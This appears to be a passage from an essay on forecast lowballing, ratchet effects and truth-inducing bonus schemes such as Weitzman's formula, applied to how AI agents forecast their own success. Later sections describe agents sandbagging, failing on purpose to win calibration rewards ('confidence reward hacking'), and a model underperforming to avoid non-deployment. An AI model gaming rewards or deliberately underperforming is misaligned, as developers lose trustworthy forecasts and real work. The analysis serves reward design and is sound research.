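Investors also came to recognize the lowballing. In *The Earnings Numbers Game*, Teoh, Yang and Zhang (2009) compared companies that beat a lowered forecast with companies that missed because their forecasts stayed too high. The first forecasts were too high in both groups. The study adjusted for the size of the errors and used 122,053 company-quarters in all.

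| Period | Share of cases with a walk-down | Extra return from walking the forecast down |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1994 | 17% | 2.5% |
| 1995–2000 | over 25% | found in only one year of six |
| 2001–2006 | under 15% | −0.34%, not distinguishable from zero |

The link between walk-downs and insider selling also disappeared in the last period, which suggests that managers noticed walk-downs had stopped working. The same paper reports a rarer pattern in which forecasts start too low and rise until the company misses them. Insiders at these companies tended to buy shares afterwards, at the depressed price. This suggests that managers push forecasts in whichever direction pays. The rarer pattern was still misleading investors in 2006.

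As walk-downs became less common, the share of cases in which the forecast was too low from start to finish rose from around 30% to about 55%, so the decline in walk-downs did not mean that forecasts had become more accurate.

Lowballing differs from underconfidence in what managers believe, which none of these studies could observe. *Corporate Managers' Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance* (Call, Hribar and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 357 managers at US-listed companies in June 2021, most of them responsible for investor relations. Among those whose companies issue earnings guidance, 60% said their private expectation was above the midpoint of the published range, and less than 7% said it was below. One manager, describing in an interview "how we play the game," said that if the internal budget was about $3 a share, he or she would probably publish $2.90, raise it a little every quarter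 to reach $2.97, and then beat that by three cents.

This is probably the clearest evidence that people lowball, but only about one in ten of the people invited took part, and the question about private expectations went to fewer than 150 of them. The managers' main reason for cautious guidance was also more defensive than the word "game" suggests. The most popular of the reasons offered was leeway in case of an unexpected downturn, which 46% said completely explained the caution. Getting analysts to issue beatable forecasts came second. 70% of managers thought missing their guidance was very likely to make their later guidance less credible, and 56% expected it to cause a significant fall in the share price.

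The same managers were badly overconfident about their precision. On average they put the chance that earnings would fall within their initial range at 78.5%, but their companies' past earnings had fallen within such ranges only about 31% of the time. A forecaster can therefore lowball a number and still be too sure of the range around it, so measuring only one of these errors would give the wrong idea about the forecaster.

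Companies still beat forecasts far more often than they miss them. If forecasts were unbiased, about half of companies would beat them in the long run, but an average of 76% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 index did so over ten years, according to the financial data firm FactSet (2026). For the third quarter of 2026, the figure was 84% with most results in, according to MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026). But total earnings were only 2.7% above the estimates, the narrowest margin in about four years, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026).

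A forecaster can raise a forecast and still be lowballing, as long as the final number is below what they believe. The manager with the $3 budget, for example, started too low and would have issued positive guidance every quarter. Recent guidance is therefore compatible with lowballing, even though it seems not to fit the walk-down story. In early September, FactSet (2026) counted 70 companies that had issued positive guidance for that quarter and 41 that had issued negative guidance.

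### Targets that rise with results

When good results this year lead to a higher target next year, people have a reason to hold back their performance as well as lowball their forecasts. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because the target goes up easily and doesn't come back down.

The standard model comes from *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983). A central planner pays a firm a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit it produces. The firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, but the planner knows only the odds. Production costs a productive firm less, so any scheme generous enough to keep an unproductive firm running leaves a productive one with a profit. If the productive firm reveals its productivity by producing a lot in the first period, the planner will offer a less generous scheme in the second and take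 that profit away. The firm may therefore do better by producing as little as an unproductive firm would.

The problem arises because the planner can't commit to leaving the scheme alone. If the firm trusted such a commitment, it wouldn't worry that a good first period would count against it later. Without one, the planner may have to offer a larger initial bonus than would otherwise make sense, to make it worthwhile for the firm to reveal high productivity.

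A simple example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a coding agent works through several batches of bugs, its reward for each batch is the number it fixes minus a target, and each target is the number it fixed in the previous batch. If *y*₁ is the number it fixes in the first batch, *T* the first target and *N* the number of batches, the total reward is

(*y*₁ − *T*) + (*y*₂ − *y*₁) + … + (*y*_*N* − *y*_*N*−1) = *y*_*N* − *T*.

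The points cancel for every batch except the last. Each extra bug the agent fixes in an earlier batch earns it a point, then loses it a point in the next batch. If effort carries any penalty for the agent, its best plan is to do nothing until the last batch. Otherwise, it has no reason either to work or to hold back before then.

If the developer removes the penalty for falling short, the worst reward for any batch is zero. An agent that fixes seven bugs every time then earns nothing after the first batch, because it only matches its target. An agent that alternates between zero and seven earns seven points every second batch, so holding back earns more even if the agent has no reason to avoid effort. Jensen describes managers who do something similar. Once they know they will miss this year's bonus, they move next year's costs into this year, which makes a bad year worse and the next target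 easier to reach.

Whether people hold back depends a great deal on the details. Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987), in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, modelled managers who get a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it. They showed that only under certain conditions do such managers produce less than they could, whereas the conventional wisdom was that they always would. They also showed that a planner can use the ratchet to get managers to reveal how fast their average capacity is growing.

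Results from experiments and field data are also mixed. In a laboratory experiment, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*) found substantial ratchet effects, but these almost vanished when they introduced competition in the labour market. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019 and confirmed that targets rise after good results. But the managers who had done well found their next target easier, so the increase hadn't taken away everything they gained from performing well. Matějka and colleagues therefore reject the ratchet effect for senior managers. They also show that the tests in earlier studies could detect a ratchet effect where none existed.

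This result depends on managers' own ratings of how difficult their targets were, and people who have just had a good year may be optimistic about the next one. It also doesn't show that the targets were honest. The pattern was stronger where successful managers had more private information about future performance and where long-term commitments were more credible. One explanation is that superiors deliberately let good performers keep some slack, meaning the gap between the performance they expect and the lower target they propose. Managers would then have no reason to sandbag, but they would still have a reason to lowball.

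### Promises and expectations

People often advise each other to under-promise and over-deliver. This advice assumes that an audience will reward people for exceeding a promise even when no formula requires it. Gneezy and Epley (2014) tested that assumption in *Worth Keeping but Not Exceeding*.

Chicago Booth describes an experiment in which 60 students could earn money for each puzzle solved, up to 40. They didn't have time to finish alone, so each had a partner who promised to solve ten. On the researchers' instructions, some partners solved five, some ten and some 15. As expected, students were less happy when their partner broke the promise than when their partner kept it. But those whose partner solved 15 were no happier than those whose partner solved ten, even though the extra puzzles earned them money. They also didn't think their partner had worked any harder.

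Imagined purchases gave a similar result. The Association for Psychological Science's *No Extra Credit for Delivering on Promises* describes an experiment in which students imagined buying concert tickets for row 10 and then receiving those seats, better ones or worse ones. They reacted badly to worse seats, and were slightly less positive about better seats than about the ones they had paid for. Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* charts people's happiness on a scale from −5 to 5, at about −3 for broken promises, 4 for kept promises and 3 for exceeded promises. Looking back later, people rated exceeded promises slightly above kept ones, so the small difference probably isn't meaningful. A final experiment suggested that people overvalue kept promises rather than undervalue exceeded ones.

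These findings undermine the second half of the advice more than the first. If breaking a promise does a lot of damage and exceeding it brings no extra benefit, it still makes sense to promise something you are almost certain to deliver. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of fixing each of ten bugs, independently of the others. If it promises seven, its expected output, it will break the promise 35% of the time, compared with 5% if it promises five. The managers in the survey wanted this kind of leeway. Promising five is honest if listeners take it as a minimum, but it misleads them, and so counts as lowballing, if they take it as the expected output.

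Gneezy also distinguishes promises from expectations. According to TIME, she found in one experiment that people were happier when something exceeded their expectations than when it only met them. She explains the difference by comparing promises to contracts, which people can keep or break but get no extra credit for exceeding. An agent's self-forecast could be taken either way. "I will fix seven of these" sounds like a promise, while "I have a 70% chance of fixing this" sounds more like an expectation. If Gneezy is right, an agent would please its users by beating a low probability, but not by beating a low promise. This matters most when people's ratings determine the reward. If a formula directly rewards the agent for beating its forecast, the agent gains from lowballing regardless of how users feel.

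### From managers to trained agents

The reward for surplus carries over to AI agents most directly. A manager has to realize that a low target brings a larger reward, and may think it wrong to set one. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can learn to lowball without planning to, or even knowing that its forecasts are misleading. If its forecasts vary even a little from one attempt to the next, the lower ones will earn more reward on average under the surprise bonus, and training will make them more common.

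Managers know things about their markets that head office can't easily check, but this advantage carries over only partly to AI agents. A developer can run copies of an agent on the same bug a hundred times and count the successes, whereas a company can't rerun a financial quarter. The agent may also know very little about its own chances, like the Claude model whose forecasts separated its successes from its failures barely better than chance. An agent without such knowledge can still learn to lowball under the surprise bonus, but the developer can then correct its forecasts more easily, at least on tasks similar to those the developer has already measured, and provided that the agent isn't also sandbagging.

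The ratchet effect may not need private knowledge either. In *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, Bhaskar models a worker and an employer who are equally unsure how hard a job is. If the employer can't see effort, a worker who slacks off makes the job look hard, which leads to easier terms later. Something similar could happen when an agent works on unfamiliar tasks, if the developer uses its early results to decide what to expect.

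But this matters only if later targets affect the reward that the agent learns from. In much of reinforcement learning, each attempt earns its own reward and the next one starts afresh. If a developer raises the target between training runs, the earlier run didn't reward the agent for keeping it low. An agent would have a reason to keep the target low if a single attempt included a series of tasks and the target moved between them. A deployed agent might also have a reason to hold back if it remembers past results, or if its instructions mention what will happen if it does well, like the model that did worse after researchers told it that a high score would prevent its deployment.

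It is less clear what takes the place of careers, shame and fatigue in AI agents. Managers leave themselves leeway because a miss damages their credibility, but a trained agent has no such reason unless its reward gives more weight to avoiding misses than to accuracy. An agent presumably doesn't get tired, so it lacks one of workers' main reasons for holding back, but a developer who penalises it for using time or computation gives it a similar reason. Competition between workers nearly eliminated the ratchet effect in the laboratory, but it may not do so among copies of one model that all learned from the same reward.

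Social pressure also limits how far people lowball. The division heads in Jensen's example had to avoid infuriating the chief executive, and the manager with a $3 budget published $2.90, not zero. An agent trained on the surprise bonus alone has no such reason to stop short of 0%. A forecast of 0% on every task would be easy to notice, but a small bonus on top of a Brier score encourages understatement of only a few points, which would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary error.

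## Can a bonus reward both an honest target and hard work?

Jensen's remedy for lowballing was to take the target out of the pay formula. That works well if nobody needs to know in advance how much will get done, but often someone does. For example, if a company has an AI agent answer customers' support tickets, it has to decide how many staff to schedule for the tickets the agent won't solve. In 1976, the economist Weitzman made the same point about Soviet factories in *The new Soviet incentive model*. Each factory used what others produced, so planners had to know roughly how much to expect from each one. A shortage of some part could be a disaster, while an unexpected surplus was almost worthless.

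The Soviet government began introducing a new bonus formula in 1971. Until then, an enterprise (a state-owned company) gained by persuading the planners that it could produce very little. The new formula let the enterprise choose its own target and reduced its bonus if it understated what it could produce.

### Three rates

The formula works in three stages. First, the planners assign the enterprise a tentative target *T*₀ and a bonus fund *B*₀ for meeting it, and announce three rates, α, β and γ. The enterprise then names its own target *T*, which can be higher or lower than the tentative one. Its planned bonus goes up by β for each unit it adds to the target and down by β for each unit it takes off. Finally, it produces some amount *y*. Each unit above its own target earns a further α, and each unit of shortfall costs γ. The bonus is therefore

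*B*₀ + β(*T* − *T*₀) + α(*y* − *T*) if it meets the target, and

*B*₀ + β(*T* − *T*₀) − γ(*T* − *y*) if it falls short.

This works only if α is positive but smaller than β, and β is smaller than γ. The official instructions required α to be at least 30% below β, and γ at least 30% above it. The enterprise then earns more for a unit it promised than for one beyond what it promised, and loses more for each promised unit it fails to produce than it gained by promising it. The surprise bonus breaks this rule because its β is zero and its α and γ are both 1.

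Suppose an agent is about to work through 100 support tickets, with α = 0.7, β = 1 and γ = 1.3. Suppose also that the bonus fund equals the tentative target, so the planned bonus is the number of tickets the agent names as its target. If the agent knows it will solve exactly 80, it earns 80 by naming 80. If it names 60, it gets 60 for the target and 0.7 for each of the 20 extra tickets, for a total of 74. If it names 100, it gets 100 minus 1.3 for each of the 20 missing tickets, which is also 74.

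The agent will rarely know its output exactly. To find its best target when it is uncertain, consider what happens if it raises the target by one ticket. If it solves enough tickets to meet the higher target, it gains β for the promise but loses the α it would have earned for a surprise, so it is β − α better off. If it falls short, it gains β but pays γ, so it is γ − β worse off. Let *P* be its chance of meeting the target. Raising the target is worthwhile as long as *P*(β − α) is larger than (1 − *P*)(γ − β). Since *P* falls as the target rises, the agent should stop where the two are equal, which gives Weitzman's main result:

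*P* = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

With the rates above, *P* is 0.3/0.6, or one half. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to solve any number of tickets between 60 and 100 should therefore name the median, 80. If the developer raises the penalty for shortfalls to 1.6, *P* becomes 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and the best target falls to about 73. The table shows the bonus the agent can expect in each case.

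| Target named | Certain to solve 80 | Between 60 and 100, γ = 1.3 | Between 60 and 100, γ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| 70 | 77 | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| 80 | 80 | 77 | 75.5 |
| 90 | 77 | 76.3 | 72.9 |
| 100 | 74 | 74 | 68 |
| Best target | 80 | 80 | about 73 |

An agent loses less from a small misstatement when it is uncertain of its output. An agent that is certain of its output loses three points by naming 70 instead of 80, while the uncertain agent loses less than one. Like the Brier score, the formula gives an uncertain agent only a weak incentive to get its forecast exactly right.

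### What the target means

The rates determine which percentile of its possible output the agent has an incentive to name, so anyone who uses the target needs to know that percentile. An agent that names 73 under the higher penalty expects to solve 80 tickets on average. If the person scheduling human staff takes 73 as the expected number, she will plan for 27 unsolved tickets instead of 20. She might also accuse the agent of lowballing because it meets its target about two times in three, although an honest agent should meet its target that often under these rates.

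The target also doesn't show how uncertain the agent is. When γ is 1.3, an agent that is certain to solve 80 tickets and one that might solve anything from 60 to 100 both set a target of 80.

Weitzman suggests setting the rates to match what the planner gains and loses. β should reflect the value of a unit that the enterprise promised in advance, α the value of an unexpected extra unit, and γ the cost of being unexpectedly one unit short. Suppose a solved ticket saves the company 1 if it knew not to schedule anyone for it, but only 0.7 if someone is already at work and waiting for it, and that an unexpected failure costs 1.3 because someone has to work overtime. If α is 0.7, β is 1 and γ is 1.3, the target that earns the agent the most is also the best number for the company to plan around. Weitzman found no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates.

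### Why holding back doesn't pay

Rearranging the formula shows why it can reward honesty and hard work together. In the ticket example, the bonus equals

β*y* − (β − α)(*y* − *T*) if the agent meets its target, and

β*y* − (γ − β)(*T* − *y*) if it falls short.

The agent earns β for each ticket it solves and loses part of its bonus for each ticket by which it misses its target. The β payment depends only on the outcome, so it doesn't affect which target is best. The penalty is proportional to the absolute error, with one rate for targets that were too high and another for targets that were too low.

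Whatever target the agent names, each ticket it leaves unsolved lowers its bonus by at least 0.7. An agent that could solve 80 tickets but names 60 and stops there therefore earns 60 instead of 80. This matters because deliberate underperformance is hard to detect from the outside when the agent's forecast matches it.

This assumes that the agent loses no points for extra effort. Suppose instead that it can solve tickets it would otherwise have failed, but only with extra computation, for which the developer deducts 1.2 points per ticket. While the agent is below its target, it makes the extra effort because each ticket solved avoids a penalty of 1.3. Once it reaches the target it stops, because another ticket would earn only 0.7. Weitzman shows that the same result then holds with the deduction for effort in place of γ. *P* becomes 0.2/0.5, or 40%, and the agent that would normally solve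 between 60 and 100 tickets names 84. It never misses this target, although it would have missed it 60% of the time without the extra effort. An agent that always meets its targets may therefore not be setting them too low.

Weitzman considers this an advantage because planners can rely more on the targets. However, an agent that finds a batch slightly easier than expected won't work harder to exceed its target, even if the company wants it to. A developer who wants the extra tickets could raise α, but only up to β, and a higher α also lowers the target the agent names.

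### Where the formula stops working

A single pass-or-fail task has no quantity to target. Suppose the coding agent with a 70% chance of fixing a bug could name any target between 0 and 1. It would have a 70% chance of meeting any positive target. With rates of 0.7, 1 and 1.3, raising the target is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 50%, so the agent would name 1. An agent with a 40% chance would name 0. As with absolute error, the target shows only whether the agent's belief is above or below a threshold, so a proper scoring rule is the better choice here.

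The developer could instead group the bugs into batches. If the agent has an independent 70% chance of fixing each of ten bugs, its best target is seven when γ is 1.3 and six when γ is 1.6. But a batch target only helps a developer who needs to know how many bugs the agent will fix, not one deciding which bugs to give it.

Risk aversion is a more familiar difficulty. A risk-averse agent names a lower target because a shortfall hurts it most when its bonus is already small. It then meets its target more often than the formula predicts, and the developer can't tell which percentile the target represents without knowing how risk-averse the agent is.

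The formula also doesn't eliminate the ratchet effect. Suppose the developer of the ticket agent sets both the tentative target and the bonus fund at 70, then raises the tentative target to 80 after a good batch without changing the fund. The agent then earns 10 points less on every later batch, whatever target it names. If later bonuses affect its choices, it has a reason to hold back on the first batch. The Soviet reform reduced this problem by setting the tentative targets and rates for each year at the start of a five-year plan. But the instructions contained vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary circumstances, and Weitzman notes that the authorities had adjusted earlier schemes when some enterprises' bonus funds grew much larger than others'.

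Weitzman thought the reform was clever, but said it was too early to judge how well it worked. Enterprises reportedly sometimes had trouble understanding it, and it wasn't clear how strictly planners applied the formula when something unexpected happened.

### IBM's salespeople in Brazil

In 1978, Jacob Gonik described a very similar formula, which IBM used for paying its salespeople in Brazil. According to Chen (2005), in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, Gonik thought managers wanted a scheme that paid people for how much they sold, rewarded effort even in areas where selling was difficult, and provided fresh information about the market. These aims conflict. Rewarding effort in a difficult area means comparing sales with what was possible there. Only the salesperson knows what was possible, and they would try to submit the lowest forecast they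 could.

Under Gonik's scheme, the salesperson submits a forecast. Pay rises with the forecast at one rate and with sales above the forecast at a lower rate, and it falls with any shortfall at a higher rate. Weitzman placed the same conditions on α, β and γ. Chen points out that choosing a forecast under this scheme is like deciding how much stock to order before knowing how much customers will buy. The best order depends on the ratio between the cost of ordering too much and the cost of ordering too little. Gonik reported that the scheme worked well at IBM.

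Chen compared it with a menu of linear contracts, a solution that economists often recommend. Each contract pays a salary plus a commission on sales, and the salesperson chooses one. Someone who knows that the market is good will accept a lower salary for a higher commission, so the choice reveals the state of the market. In Chen's model, sales depend on effort, the state of the market and chance. The salesperson is risk-averse and knows whether the market is good or poor. The firm sees only the salesperson's forecast or choice of contract and the final sales, and it must decide how much to produce before it knows those sales.

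Across 81 numerical examples, Gonik's scheme earned the firm about 4% more profit on average than offering everyone the same linear contract, and the menu earned about 4% more than Gonik's scheme. Chen attributes the menu's advantage to its ability to encourage more effort when the market is good. Under Gonik's scheme, the salesperson puts in the same effort whatever the state of the market, because effort depends only on the rate at which pay rises with the forecast. The size of these gaps doesn't mean much because, as Chen notes, changing the firm's operating costs can make the percentages as large or small as one likes.

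The menu also gains its advantage by giving up one of Gonik's aims, rewarding effort, when the market is poor. Chen's formulas imply that in all 81 examples, the contract for a poor market has a commission of zero, so a salesperson there gets a fixed salary and has no reason to make an effort. The firm accepts this because any commission would make that contract more attractive to salespeople in good markets, and the firm would then have to pay them more to choose the other one. Gonik's scheme rewards effort in both markets and is simpler to run. Adding a sales territory requires one new number, its quota, while the menu requires two for each state the new market might be in.

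For an AI agent, the choice between the menu and the simpler formula probably depends on whether the agent has any reason to hold back effort. The menu does better in Chen's model because it lets the firm vary how much effort it pays for. If an agent has no reason to hold back, this flexibility adds little, and the simpler formula is likely to be enough.

### Do people respond to the formula?

Accountants call formulas like these truth-inducing schemes because people earn the most by naming the performance they really expect as their target. These schemes are rare in market economies, so most evidence on whether they work comes from laboratory experiments.

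In a 1988 experiment, Chow et al. had people perform a production task and help set their own targets, some under a truth-inducing scheme and others under a slack-inducing one. There was significantly less slack under the truth-inducing scheme when the superior did not know how much the subordinate could produce, but no significant difference between the schemes when the superior did know. A plausible explanation is that people are reluctant to name a low target in front of someone who knows it is too low. If the same is true of agents, the bonus formula matters most on unfamiliar work, where the developer has no record of how often the agent succeeds.

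*Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack* (Hobson, Mellon and Stevens, 2011) gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. It analyses an experiment in which 104 accounting students translated numbers into letters over five paid rounds of three minutes each. Before each round, the students named a production target. Half received $1.35 a round plus five cents for each unit above their target, so their best target was zero. The others received ten cents for each unit in their target, plus five cents for each unit they produced above it, and lost 15 cents for each unit they fell short. Under Weitzman's formula, these rates made the best target the median, which a student had an even chance of reaching.

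Both groups were told that the company wanted them to set targets at the level they expected to produce. In the final round, students under the slack-inducing scheme set their targets 41% below their expected production, compared with 4% under the truth-inducing scheme. Hobson and colleagues estimated expected production from the previous two rounds, so a gap of 4% could easily be due to students getting faster or slower. The truth-inducing scheme therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the slack. Students who cared only about money would have set their targets 100% below what they expected to produce, so many under the slack-inducing scheme gave up some of their earnings to set a more honest target.

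The experiment was mainly about what the students thought of slack. Afterwards, they rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that setting a target significantly below their forecast would have been unethical. The average was 4.81 under the slack-inducing scheme and 3.83 under the truth-inducing one, where 4 was neutral. The group that had lowballed more was also more likely to condemn it, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were justifying their own behaviour. Hobson and colleagues argue that the slack-inducing scheme set the students' interests against honesty, which made them see the target as a moral question.

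Another possibility is that the two groups were judging different acts. Under the truth-inducing scheme, people who named a low target would mostly have hurt themselves, so it seems reasonable to see that as a mistake rather than a wrong. Either way, a company that introduces such a scheme may get more honest targets from people who think less about honesty. That could become a problem if the company later removed the scheme, though the experiment didn't test this.

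### When the penalties are too strong

Setting the rates correctly is harder than it looks from the formula, because people may not weigh gains and losses equally. Scheele, Thonemann and Slikker studied this in *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm* (2017). They started with a pharmaceutical company whose product managers forecast too high rather than too low. The managers earned bonuses for sales, and a high forecast ensured plenty of stock to sell.

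In a pilot project, one of the company's national sales units began rewarding these managers for accurate forecasts. The reward was only 6% of a manager's variable pay, or less than 1% of their annual salary. Even so, the share of forecasts for consumer products that were too high fell from 69% to 55%, compared with the roughly 50% expected from unbiased forecasts. The pilot had no comparison group, so something else may have contributed to the drop. The money may also have mattered less than having to discuss the results with a superior. One head of product management said, "nobody likes to present an objective that he did not meet."

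The laboratory experiments isolated the effect of the pay formula. In each pair of participants, one played a salesperson, who learned the state of the market and sent a forecast, and the other decided how much to order. The salesperson earned a bonus for each unit sold, so they gained if their partner ordered too much. With no penalty for errors, forecasts were about 41 units too high on average, in a market where demand averaged 100.

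Scheele then calculated which penalties would lead someone who cared only about money to forecast honestly. With a bonus of 10 points per unit sold, persuading the partner to order one more unit is worth about 5 points, because that unit sells about half the time. To cancel this out, the penalty per unit for forecasting too high has to be 10 points larger than the penalty for forecasting too low, since each applies about half the time. Scheele tested two pairs of penalties with this difference: 10 for too high and 0 for too low, and 12 and 2. The forecasts were 17 and 15 units too low, respectively.

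The participants were more sensitive to the penalties than the calculation had assumed. Scheele estimated that a penalty of one point affected their forecasts about 3.6 times as much as a sales bonus of one point, and that they also disliked distorting their forecasts, regardless of the penalties. A fairly small difference between the two penalties should therefore be enough to keep forecasts honest. Scheele tested penalties of 12 and 10, and of 7 and 5, with 32 new participants. Their forecasts were on average 0.2 units too low and 3.6 units too high, which is close to honest. Penalties with the original difference of 10 points again produced forecasts that were too low, by about 7 and 8 units.

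An agent trained to maximise its average reward has no obvious reason to weigh a penalty at 3.6 times its value, so rates based on the simple calculation might suit it better than they suited these participants. A developer can check this by having the agent name targets for many batches of tickets and counting how often it meets them. If the rates should lead the agent to name its median result, it should meet its target about half the time. If it meets the target 80% of the time without spending extra effort, it is either responding to the rates differently than the formula assumes or underestimating what it can do. Lowering the penalty for shortfalls would raise its targets in the first case and might raise them in the second, but in the second the agent would still be wrong about its abilities.

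## When does an agent gain by failing on purpose?

A proper score makes an honest forecast the best choice for an agent that always does its best, but an agent forecasting its own work can also do worse on purpose. The coding agent with a 70% chance of fixing a bug could lower its chance to 35% by sabotaging half of its attempts, or to zero by submitting an empty patch. It gains from this if the expected score for an honest forecast is higher at the lower chance of success than at 70%.

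Under the Brier score alone, an honest agent with chance *p* of success has an expected score of −*p*(1 − *p*), which is −0.21 at 70%. If it forecasts 0% and makes sure it fails, it scores 0, the highest score possible. Forecasting 100% and making sure it succeeds would score the same, but success is usually much harder to guarantee, so any agent that isn't sure of success gains by failing on purpose. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

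### How much success has to be worth

The obvious remedy is to pay for success as well. If the developer adds 1 point for fixing the bug, an honest agent expects

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

This always rises with *p*. The agent with a 70% chance expects 0.49 if it tries and 0 if it fails on purpose, so it should try. Now suppose the developer cares a lot about accurate forecasts and doubles the Brier penalty. The honest agent then expects

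*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1),

which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. On a bug it has a 30% chance of fixing, the agent expects −0.12 from an honest attempt, so it does better by forecasting 0% and failing.

More generally, if success earns *R* points and the developer multiplies the Brier penalty by *k*, the agent gains by failing on purpose when *p* is below 1 − *R*/*k*. It never gains this way if *R* is at least *k*, the largest possible penalty for a bad forecast.

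| Reward | Honest agent expects | At 30% | At 70% | Failing on purpose pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | *p* | 0.30 | 0.70 | never |
| Brier score only | −*p*(1 − *p*) | −0.21 | −0.21 | below 100% |
| Success and Brier score | *p*² | 0.09 | 0.49 | never |
| Success and doubled Brier score | *p*(2*p* − 1) | −0.12 | 0.28 | below 50% |
| Success and logarithmic score | *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) | −0.31 | 0.09 | below about 65% |

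These thresholds are for an agent that chooses its forecast and its effort together. Once an agent has stated a forecast *q*, it can choose only its effort. Under the doubled Brier penalty, success then earns it 4*q* − 1 points more than failure. If it honestly forecast 20%, that difference is negative, so it gains by failing. If it honestly forecast 40%, it gains by trying, although it would have done better by forecasting 0% and giving up. With the single Brier penalty and a point for success, the difference is 2*q*, which is never negative. The incentive to fail after forecasting matters when forecasts are made in advance, because the agent then has the whole task in which to make its forecast come true.

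The surprise bonus, which is the outcome minus the forecast, gives an agent no reason to fail, because success scores one point more than failure whatever the forecast. But combining the bonus with a Brier score can encourage an agent both to understate its chances and to fail on purpose. If the combined score is 0.6 times the bonus minus the squared forecast error, an agent with a 70% chance of success when it tries does best to forecast 40%, which scores −0.12 on average. It would score 0 by forecasting 0% and deliberately failing.

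### Three conditions

Tan and colleagues define a class of rewards that never make deliberate failure pay. They consider any reward made of two parts, *f*(*q*) for a success and *g*(*q*) for a failure, and require three things of it:

- Interpretability: a success earns more when the agent was more confident, and a failure earns less.
- Proper scoring: the agent's best forecast is its true chance of success.
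- Best effort: an honest agent expects to earn more when its chance of success is higher.

The Brier and logarithmic scores meet every condition except the last. Interpretability is redundant as a separate condition, because Tan and colleagues prove that every proper score has it.

Savage's result, described earlier, represents a proper score by a curve whose height at *p* is the reward an honest agent expects when its chance of success is *p*. Best effort means that this curve never slopes downwards. Its slope at *p* is *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), the reward for success minus the reward for failure. Because the curve bends upwards, its slope is smallest at *p* = 0, so a developer only has to check that the reward for success is at least as large as the reward for failure at a forecast of zero. With a *k*-fold Brier penalty and one point for success, those rewards are 1 − *k* and 0, so *k* can be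 at most 1.

Rewards built from bets, as in the proposal by Kalai and colleagues for grading language models, always pass this test. An agent that forecasts 0% declines every bet and earns nothing. An honest agent with a better chance accepts only bets that favour it, so trying can't lower its expected reward. Tan and colleagues also show that essentially every safe reward is a collection of such bets plus fixed amounts for success and failure, with the amount for success at least as large.

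However, a reward that meets all three conditions guarantees best effort only when effort carries no penalty, because the gain from trying can still be very small. Under the *p*² reward, raising the chance of success from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the expected reward, but raising it from zero to 10% adds only 0.01. If the developer also deducts 0.02 for the computation an attempt uses, an agent with a 10% chance does better by giving up. With a reward for success only, the same attempt would be worth 0.08 after the deduction.

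### Why the logarithmic penalty needs a floor

With the logarithmic score, no fixed reward for success is large enough to remove the incentive to fail on purpose. The penalty for succeeding after forecasting *q* is −ln *q*, which grows without limit as *q* approaches zero. An agent that honestly forecasts 1% and then succeeds loses 4.6 points, more than the one point it gets for success. Reducing the weight on the score helps, but even with a weight of 0.19, an agent still gains by failing on purpose if its chance of success is below about 1.3%.

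Clipping removes this remaining incentive. The developer sets a floor and treats every forecast below it as equal to the floor, which caps the penalty. If the floor is ε, the weight on the logarithmic score can safely be as high as 1/ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 0.22 for a floor of 1%. In their experiments, Tan and colleagues had models state a whole number from 0 to 100 and converted a stated 0 to a probability of about 0.5%. They chose a weight of 0.19, at which a success with the lowest possible forecast earns exactly 0 and a failure with that forecast earns very slightly less.

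Clipping would need a floor of about 27% to remove the gain from failing on purpose under a logarithmic score with its full weight of 1. The developer then couldn't tell a 5% forecast from a 25% one. The doubled Brier penalty has the same problem because it needs a floor of 25%.

### What models learned to do

To test whether models exploit these rewards, Tan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three small language models: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 billion), and Google's Gemma 4 E2B. The models answered questions and then stated their confidence. Two of the four datasets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, contain maths problems. In the third, HotpotQA, each question comes with ten passages, two of which are relevant. The fourth is HotpotQA with two passages removed from each question. Easy questions kept both relevant passages, medium ones lost one,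 and hard ones lost both, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

They trained only Qwen 2.5 on all four datasets. The table shows the percentage of test questions it answered correctly.

| Reward during training | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 25.0 | 16.3 | 43.6 | 27.9 |
| Success only | 67.4 | 42.4 | 65.7 | 42.0 |
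| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Success and Brier score | 66.8 | 40.6 | 65.0 | 41.7 |
| Success and doubled Brier score | 67.1 | 0.0 | 65.1 | 28.6 |
| Success and logarithmic score | 63.4 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 9.5 |
| Success and logarithmic score, weight 0.19 | 66.6 | 43.3 | 65.4 | 41.9 |

With the Brier score alone, the model got about one answer in 10,000 right, and the logarithmic score alone had the same effect. Gemma 4's accuracy also fell to zero, and Qwen 3's to 1% or less. These models were almost perfectly calibrated because they stated the lowest confidence they could and were nearly always wrong.

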